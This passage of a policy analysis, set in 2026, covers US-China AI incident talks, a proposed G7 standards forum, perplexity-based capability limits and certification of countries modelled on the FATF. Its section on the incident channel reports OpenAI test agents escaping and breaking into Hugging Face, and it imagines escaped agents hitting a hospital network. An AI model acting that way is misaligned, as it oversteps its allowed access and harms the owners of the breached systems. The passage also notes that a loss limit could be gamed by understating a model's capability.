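| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
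| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which carries the official Chinese list, uses "AI" throughout. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and signed an order on 29 September to replace it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In this usage, super intelligence (SI) means any AI, including a program that drafts emails, so the American and Chinese texts cover the same technology. However, an official who takes "SI incident" literally could decide that an ordinary model's misbehaviour is too minor to report.

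The two texts differ slightly on dates, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Both use the phrase "next exchange", which suggests that the two governments count the September talks as the first session.

Neither text limits what anyone may build. Xi had urged safeguards at the White House, but Trump was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list mentions the memorandum separately from the AI channel and does not connect the two.

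### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The two countries would use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such rentals had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the announcement, but did not resolve the dispute over chips.

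The meeting's main reported result on AI is an agreement to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The Chinese accounts contain neither this phrase nor Trump's "joint guardrails". In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination against AI's "security risks", and for AI to remain under human control. The version on the Chinese government's website has "safety risks" instead, probably because one Chinese word covers both meanings. In Xinhua's longer account, Trump also calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

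Neither government appears to have published a list of guardrails. Without one, nobody can tell whether a particular model or attack would violate them, so it is safer to read the announcement as an intention to agree on some rules. On the same day, Trump reaffirmed that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

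The evidence for the understanding on military AI is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the rule more narrowly, as one against launching major military operations without a human. The broad version would cover a drone choosing a single target or a ship's automatic defence against missiles, while the narrow one might cover neither. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who spends only a few seconds approving a machine's list of targets is involved in some sense.

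If China confirmed even the narrow version, the two countries would have gone well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's words about human control are consistent with such a promise but do not amount to one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

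It is also unclear whether the dialogue session promised for November in the Chinese text took place. Neither the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention one, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Washington may count the leaders' own conversation as the session, since Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

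Russia is not part of the AI dialogue, though Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a separate declaration on peace. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the three promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The summary in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) covers UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but does not mention AI.

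### The channel and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose users include Chinese companies, in July. The United States and China had not yet agreed on a channel, but the incident is a good test of what they have since designed.

Bessent thinks either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI is an American company, so the United States would have alerted China. But OpenAI or Hugging Face would first have needed to tell a federal office, and neither of the two September texts obliges a company to do so. The governments also have not said who would staff the channel at either end.

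The threshold is just as uncertain, because the White House text does not define an incident. Under the test the United States proposed before the summit, the break-in would have counted only if somebody judged it a threat to national security, and an attack on a private company's website might not qualify. It probably would qualify under Bessent's later phrase, "serious incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what an alert would have to contain.

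Once the message arrived, Chinese officials would presumably want to know whether the agents were still running, how they had escaped and whether they had touched any Chinese accounts. The United States would not have to answer, and OpenAI could continue testing. The public texts set no deadline for a reply and do not provide for a joint investigation, whereas MIRI's draft at least sets deadlines for answering a formal concern.

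Washington would also have had reasons to stay silent. An alert might have revealed what an unreleased model could do and shown a rival where an American company's security was weak. And once the break-in was public, Beijing would have learned little from an alert beyond what was already in the news.

The channel would be more useful if the agents had broken into computers in China. Chinese defenders would have seen an intrusion from American machines and might have taken it for a government cyberattack. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong, with technical details to help stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. This is close to Bessent's stated aim for the dialogue, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Beijing would have to believe the message, and a government that really was attacking could send the same one. A country that can't verify an alert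 can judge it only by the sender's earlier alerts, so the two countries would do well to practise on minor incidents.

Models that anyone can download raise a different problem. Bessent has complained that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a criminal in a third country ran a downloaded Chinese model on rented machines, its developer and the Chinese government might never hear of the attack, in which case China could not send the warning it was supposed to send. The September texts do not deal with this case, and Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

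Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 agreement that created that link specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. Washington and Beijing have not published these details for their channel. Even with a working line, either government can decline a call. The Pentagon said China's defence minister declined one from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

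### A quick agreement that is easy to drop

The two governments agreed in May to talk and approved a channel in September, much faster than states usually negotiate a treaty, and they needed no new institution. Because the two countries dominate AI computing, any practice both adopted, such as testing models before release, would apply to many of the most capable systems.

An agreement this informal is also easy to abandon because neither country has to give notice, whereas MIRI's draft requires a year's notice. The Geneva channel lapsed when one government changed, and the channel that replaced it depends heavily on the relationship between two presidents. Because the AI talks have developed alongside trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt them too. BigGo Finance reports that the current trade truce expires in January.

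Decisions in the dialogue need both governments' consent, so either can block them. No inspector checks what either side reports. The agreement sets no penalty for hiding a serious incident, though a government that did so would risk its rival's anger if the truth came out. Control over chips gives the United States powerful leverage. It could in principle offer China better access in return for openness about accidents, but it has not linked the two. Bessent defends American technological leadership as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which gives China little hope of getting better chips through good conduct.

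Other countries get no direct benefit from the channel. If escaped agents broke into a hospital network in Brazil, neither September text would require the United States or China to tell the Brazilian government. Other countries might benefit indirectly if the channel prevented a conflict between the two, but they have no say in how it works.

### Necessary first step or substitute for wider rules?

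Supporters have made only modest claims for the agreement so far. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said in comments published by ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that Chinese officials worried that America might not regulate its most advanced models enough. After the summit, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

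Their case is reasonable. Two governments that cannot agree on what an incident is are unlikely to agree on a limit for training runs, let alone on inspectors to enforce it. Regular meetings also let officials learn whom to call. But a first step has to lead to further agreements, and the United States has been explicit about what it does not want these talks to lead to. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue with China but, as Stan reports, rejects "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

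The main reason to fear that the talks will displace wider rules is that Washington has less cause to bargain with other countries if it can get the warnings it needs from Beijing alone. Croucher makes a related complaint about the declaration with Putin, arguing that the three leaders agree on little except that they should answer to no one, including countries without a UN veto. States outside the AI dialogue could make a similar complaint about it.

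When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI rules, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States as well (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China gives up little by taking this position, since no UN body can make it accept a rule on AI.

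The fear that bilateral talks will displace American participation in global frameworks is probably overstated. Trump rejected global rules at the UN in the same month as Xi's visit, and cancelling the talks would not have changed his mind. The more likely harm is that Washington and Beijing will decide by themselves what counts as a serious incident or a frontier model, and other governments may end up using definitions they had no say in. Brookings lists expansion to international cooperation among the open questions. As a modest start, the two governments could pass each alert on to any country whose computers are at risk, which would not require a treaty.

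## The US-led standards forum proposed at the 2026 G7 summit

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI promoted a US-led international forum that would set safety standards for the most advanced AI models. Countries and companies that met the standards would get access to the technology. Unlike the US-China dialogue, the forum would be open to other governments, and access to the technology would give them a reason to join. OpenAI and other AI companies put the idea to the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) at their June summit in Évian, France. The forum still has no charter or published voting rule.

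### From a global body to a forum of democracies

In July 2024, Sam Altman proposed a similar US-led coalition, with China as the opponent. The coalition would use better security, more data centres and export controls to keep its lead over authoritarian governments (Fortune, 2024).

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane's model was the IAEA, to which China belongs. Governments could build the body by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, with similar institutes abroad.

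By the G7 lunch on 17 June, the forum's proposed membership had narrowed. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Lehane describing a forum for "the different democratic countries". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led standards body working closely with "the international democratic community". The lunch itself was not limited to democracies, since Altman sat next to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt. France had also invited Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea.

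Altman's article in the *Financial Times* on 1 July is less clear about whether China could join. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes its offer of technology to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". China could in principle meet that condition, and Altman cited the IAEA as proof that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. But Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards* summarised the offer as AI for "allies". Two weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, placed the same forum within a global approach "built on democratic values".

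| | Is China in? | Who sets the standards? | What do members get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, 13 May | Yes, as a member | A US-led body, perhaps built from national safety institutes | Safer and more resilient AI systems |
| Évian lunch, 17 June | Apparently not | A US-led body working with other democracies and the companies | A path to continued access to advanced models |
| Altman, 1 July | Unclear | Government representatives, independent experts and others | Access for those that follow the rules |

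The audience may explain some of these changes. Lehane spoke in May as American officials were preparing to raise AI with Xi, and in June to reporters after a lunch with American allies. The forum's purpose depends on China's membership, because it could try to restrain both great powers if China joined but would otherwise organise only the American side of the competition.

OpenAI has been more consistent about the technical work. In June, its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* described a network of national institutes that would agree on test methods and accept one another's results. An institute would record which version of a model it tested, what tools the model could use, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities and how it checked the findings. Another government could then rely on the result without repeating the test. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation,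 which is to turn broad international standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check.

### Access in return for following the rules

Altman's offer resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange of civilian technology for restraint, but Altman and Lehane have said little about what the rules would require of a country that builds no advanced models of its own. It might have to protect the models from theft and prevent their use in cyberattacks. It might also have to stop its companies from training cheap rival models on the models' outputs, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of doing. A country with its own AI developers would presumably have to accept rules on training and testing as well.

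Offering access to the technology is a good way to recruit members, but a poor way to restrain either great power, because it appeals most to countries that need little restraint. Kenya cannot build a leading model and would benefit greatly from access, but nobody is worried about a dangerous training run there. China has capable models of its own and could refuse the offer. The United States would gain nothing from it because it already has the technology.

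Altman also wrote that the forum could be "a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race. To do that, it would need some power over OpenAI itself. The forum could not punish OpenAI by withholding OpenAI's own models, so it would need another penalty, such as a loss of foreign customers or action under US law. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because developers train their models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

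### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

About a week before the Évian lunch, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of security concerns. The order showed how easily the US government could withdraw access. Anthropic, which had warned in the spring about the cyber risk from its Mythos technology, pulled both models and restored Fable 5 roughly three weeks later.

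The order, as reported, applied to foreigners in general, whether or not their governments had broken any rule, so a forum member in good standing would have lost access too. If a hospital in Nairobi had built its records system on Fable 5, Kenya's compliance with every standard would not have kept the system running. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to sell to countries that follow the rules, but the Commerce Department can overrule them at short notice.

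The restrictions worried the countries that a forum would want to recruit. At an expert discussion on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said many partners in an American supply-chain initiative were seeking reassurance about access to advanced US models. They also said several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing Chinese and American ones, where American models were harder to get or afford.

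But the government acted amid security concerns, which a forum with agreed tests might have settled before the models went on sale. Lehane made roughly this argument at Évian, where he hoped that standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access". The restoration of Fable 5 within weeks also suggests that Washington did not want a permanent ban. Still, the promise would become credible only if the United States accepted a limit on its discretion, for example by guaranteeing members notice, a reason and a chance to appeal before it cut them off. No American official appears to have offered that. Washington also decided who got early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went first to partners that the US government had approved.

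### What Washington built instead

The administration has its own arrangements for advanced AI, but none is an international standards body. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the scheme, while the standards agency that houses CAISI is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days other than identifying which models it covers.

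Altman told Axios that OpenAI put its Astra model through the review before releasing it, but stressed that the process was voluntary. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework. If other governments cannot read it, they could hardly adopt it as a common standard.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative whose partners were worried about access, is the closest thing to a US-led AI club. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. One planned project would certify and trace shipments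 of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs.

Pax Silica sets no safety rules for AI models, and several participants in the July discussion questioned what it had to offer without a public plan. But it shows that the United States can quickly assemble a group of countries when it wants to. At the same summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

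Trump then made a separate agreement with the companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. They agreed to control and monitor their models during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor is to report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this means each company's own board. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

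In early December the White House added a deadline of 31 January 2027 for the companies to set minimum standards for AI oversight, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is closer to a standards process than anything Washington had done before, but it concerns American companies and gives foreign governments no role.

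Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that Altman told employees the companies would have to create it without the government. At Évian, Altman had urged the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

### The Hiroshima Process

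The G7 already had a scheme for advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 presidency of the group. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes the answers. A company that answers badly or not at all faces no penalty other than embarrassment.

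Officials updated the reporting framework in May, around the time the G7's digital ministers met. The new version uses more data sources, and its backers are encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and discussed incident sharing and supply chains.

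G7 leaders ignored the Hiroshima Process within weeks of its update, even though it has a questionnaire, an institution to run it and participating companies. That is a discouraging precedent for a second G7 standards project. Members of a new forum could still start with the Hiroshima reports, by requiring a completed one from any developer that wanted its model certified. This would give companies a reason to answer carefully.

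### Wheeler's two conditions

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks the G7 should accept the companies' offer on two conditions. He argues that the executives want one set of rules mainly because differing national rules would break up their market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Wheeler calls their concern legitimate and thinks governments can use it to get something in return.

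Wheeler wants governments and civil society to take part in the process along with the companies. Technical standards usually deal with how products work, such as how AI agents communicate with each other, but Wheeler also wants standards for how the companies behave. These might require companies to let outside developers connect to their systems, keep computing power available to others and submit to audits of their conduct. A process limited to technical matters would solve the companies' problem but give only the appearance of government action.

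The second condition is enforcement. Wheeler regards a standard without it as only a suggestion. In finance, for example, countries that ignore the G7's standards on money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce international rules on bank capital. In both cases, somebody outside the standards body can penalize those who don't comply. For AI models, the enforcers would have to be national regulators or governments that control access to large markets.

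Wheeler's first condition would strengthen the forum's claim to legitimacy, since people affected by AI would have some say in the rules. But the behavioural standards are mostly about competition, and a company could satisfy all of them while training a model it cannot control. The second condition is harder to meet than Wheeler acknowledges, because most of the companies are American. Other G7 members could keep a non-compliant model out of their own markets, but only the United States could stop an American company from training it.

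### A forum led by one of the competitors

If the United States led the forum, it would judge its own companies while competing with China. An American chair would be under pressure at home to treat OpenAI or Google leniently, particularly if strict rules seemed likely to help Chinese developers. China has little reason to let its main competitor write the standards, even if Lehane's May version would give China a seat. China belongs to the IAEA, but no single country leads that agency.

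The case for American leadership is that the United States has legal authority over most of the important AI companies. Lehane's July essay describes a way to use that authority. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar safety laws, which together cover published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Congress would turn these into a national law, which would form the basis of the international framework. A forum built this way could bind American companies through American courts, which no UN body can do. However, other members would be adopting rules written largely in Sacramento and Washington, and the plan depends on Congress. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after he testified there in 2023, but it still has not.

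The United States does not seem to want to lead the forum. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 1 September, before a G20 ministerial meeting in North Carolina where Altman was a guest, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. A US-led forum outside the G20 would not strictly contradict this request, but Trump rejected international AI governance at the UN later that month, which makes such a forum unlikely soon.

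No other government appears to have taken up the forum either. Lehane said after the Évian lunch that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea, but he was also promoting it. According to an OpenAI official, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum favourably to the Financial Stability Board at the lunch, but the comparison does not commit Canada to anything. Carney once chaired the board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis.

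Britain is pursuing the closest alternative. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a global AI agreement and has presented the country as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The planned text, the Manchester Compact, would cover people's ability to intervene when AI systems act, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). The plan avoids the main weakness of a forum of democracies because China is a G20 member, but it still needs both great powers to agree, which *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) identifies as the condition for its success.

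### Limits on capability

On 30 November OpenAI moved from standards for releasing models to limits on how capable they may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that day by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence, in the word's older, narrower sense, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

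Eight days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had suggested perplexity as the unit for such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 at the first point, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. The loss for each word is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies would promise not to go below an agreed figure until they could monitor what such models do.

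Unlike the ceiling on training operations in MIRI's draft treaty, a perplexity limit would not loosen as algorithms improve, because perplexity measures what the training achieved. But outsiders can learn a model's perplexity only if the company gives them access to the model or reports the figure honestly, whereas they can look for chips and electricity use themselves.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss covers only the first stage of training, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Second, a limit on loss would push companies to put more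 effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit does not apply. Third, Kaplan thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and a bad score is much easier to produce than a good one.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, and says that it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The same argument applies between the United States and China, yet neither company's proposal includes China.

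## Certifying countries and cutting trade with those that fail

Nobody has said what would happen to a country that broke the standards of the forum discussed at the G7. An older paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposed trade restrictions for countries that fall short. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit how each country regulates AI and certify those that meet a common standard. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

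The IAIO would certify whole jurisdictions and leave companies and models to national regulators. Trager and colleagues took this design from the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering, so there is some evidence of how it works in practice.

### From standard to trade ban

The IAIO would begin by writing a standard with national regulators and industry. Trager and colleagues sketch one that requires each country to run a licensing system. Developers would need a licence for each model that takes more than about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and companies that train on a large scale would also need a company licence. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether.

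Suppose Malaysia, which hosts many large data centres, applies for a certificate. Auditors would check that Malaysian law contains these rules and that the regulator has the staff and powers to apply them. They would not test any AI models. If Malaysia lacked specialists, it could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf, but Malaysian authorities would still impose any penalties.

If Malaysia passed, its companies could sell AI products to other members and buy chips from them. If it failed, each member would apply its own trade laws against it. The import ban would cover any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. That could include a washing machine whose software was written by an AI model from that country, and a customs officer would have no way to see how the software was written. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than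 physical products. The ban on selling chips looks more practical than the import ban.

World Trade Organization rules limit trade bans but make exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security. Trager and colleagues think the IAIO's measures would probably qualify because they would be based on an agreed international standard. But a trade panel would ask whether a less restrictive measure could work as well, and a country under a ban could argue that members should test its products instead.

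Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes a basic version of enforcement from a strong one. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which every government would rather leave to another. Under the strong version, punishment is automatic, and governments would have to make an effort to prevent it. However, fewer countries would agree to start on these terms. Trager and colleagues also warn that if an important market left, others might follow until only the basic version, or nothing, remained.

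### How the great powers would fit in

The International AI Organization (IAIO) would be open to any country whose regulation met the standard. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found it without a treaty and rely on trade pressure to bring in the rest. They leave the voting rule open but suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would guarantee the great powers a voice, though not necessarily a veto. Other states, technical experts and civil society groups would also have seats.

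Countries would also inspect their own companies. Trager and colleagues worry that a state could use international inspections to steal a rival's technical secrets, so only American regulators would inspect OpenAI, and only Chinese regulators would inspect DeepSeek. The IAIO would assess the regulators. This makes the plan easier for the United States and China to accept, although other countries would have more trouble trusting it. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared the agency's work to lift inspections, which would be less credible if the building's owner did them.

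The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues left it out because private companies led the field and arms control is slow. But a great power that expected to fail an audit could move its riskiest AI training into a defence programme.

### Chips as the reward

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes access to chips as the main incentive. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut the rules. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

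The threat to cut trade is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The rewards are harder to design. Poorer members might get subsidised access to models, computing power for running them, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country could accept chips and model files and then leave, so the benefits have to be generous but hard to keep after leaving.

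Later proposals have combined the two ideas. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify national regulation and that a "Secure Chips Agreement" bar uncertified states from importing advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt large training runs, based partly on anti-money-laundering rules. Sellers of computing power would check their customers' identities, as banks do.

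The United States planned to sort every country into one of three groups for chip access, under a rule due to take effect in May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, China and Russia could not have bought the chips at all, and most other countries would have fallen in between. The Trump administration withdrew the rule days before that date. The groups mostly followed political alliances, so passing a good AI law would not have moved a country into the least restricted group.

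No government appears to have adopted either plan, and a common standard still looks distant. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions in national AI rules. Most concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights, areas where older laws already banned the underlying conduct. Only a handful of jurisdictions prohibit dangerous capabilities, which are the IAIO's main concern.

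Grading countries is difficult too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades jurisdictions in tiers from S (the best) to D. For AI agents, a jurisdiction needs only a policy specific to them to reach the middle tier, B, while the two higher tiers also require regulatory action. An IAIO auditor who checked only for a written policy would certify countries that never enforce theirs.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests certifying products and companies' management systems rather than whole countries. Countries would recognise one another's certificates, so a careful developer in a badly regulated country could still sell abroad. But a product certificate doesn't protect against a dangerous model that its developer never sells.

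### How the FATF lists a country

The closest working model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations for national laws and enforcement. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, describes how the FATF judges a country.

A small team of legal, financial and law-enforcement experts visits the country two or three times. It grades the country's laws against each recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. It also grades the system's effectiveness on 11 outcomes, because a country can pass good laws and ignore them. The country may dispute its grades before the members adopt the report. The process often takes more than a year.

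A country with many serious failings gets a year to fix them. If it does too little, it agrees an action plan with the FATF and goes on the public "grey list". A country that refuses to commit to a plan goes on the blacklist, and one that makes too little progress on its plan may also be blacklisted. In February 2021, nineteen countries were on the grey list and only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist.

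The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries. Grey-listing works mainly through banks and investors, who may pull back because they see more risk or because extra checks on customers cost money. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. That is a large change in law and regulation, though it is hard to tell how much money laundering it prevented.

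### What a listing costs

Kida and Paetzold studied capital flows from 2000 to 2017 into 89 emerging and developing economies, a group they widened to include a few richer ones. They left out China because of its size and other unusual features. A country in trouble may lose investment whether or not the FATF lists it, so they needed to separate the effect of listing from everything else that affects capital flows.

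This part of the study started with 2,842 candidate variables, including exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. A statistical method called lasso selected the variables that best predicted capital inflows, and then those that best predicted listing. An ordinary regression then estimated the effect of listing while controlling for both sets. Missing data reduced the sample to 81 countries, of which 28 had been on the list.

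Listing a country reduced its capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would therefore receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter around the time of its listing. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

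The true effect may well be smaller. Listings made up only about 0.7 percent of the observations, and the estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 percent depending on how many quarters around the announcement the study included. The method also can't control for unmeasured factors. If a bank scandal both frightened investors and drew the FATF's attention, the study could attribute to the listing a fall in inflows that the scandal caused. Inflows also recovered after the initial shock.

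*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, which is between a sixth and a third of the IMF paper's figure but still enough to worry a finance minister. Part of its analysis compares flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decisions, so a slow-moving cause such as a recession is less likely to distort the result.

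AI customers might not avoid listed countries as banks do. A bank avoids them partly because its regulator may punish it for handling dirty money. A company that buys a cheap model from a badly regulated country runs no such risk, and may even prefer a model with fewer restrictions. The IAIO would therefore need governments to impose trade bans, which is much more to ask of them than publishing a list.

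### Aviation audits

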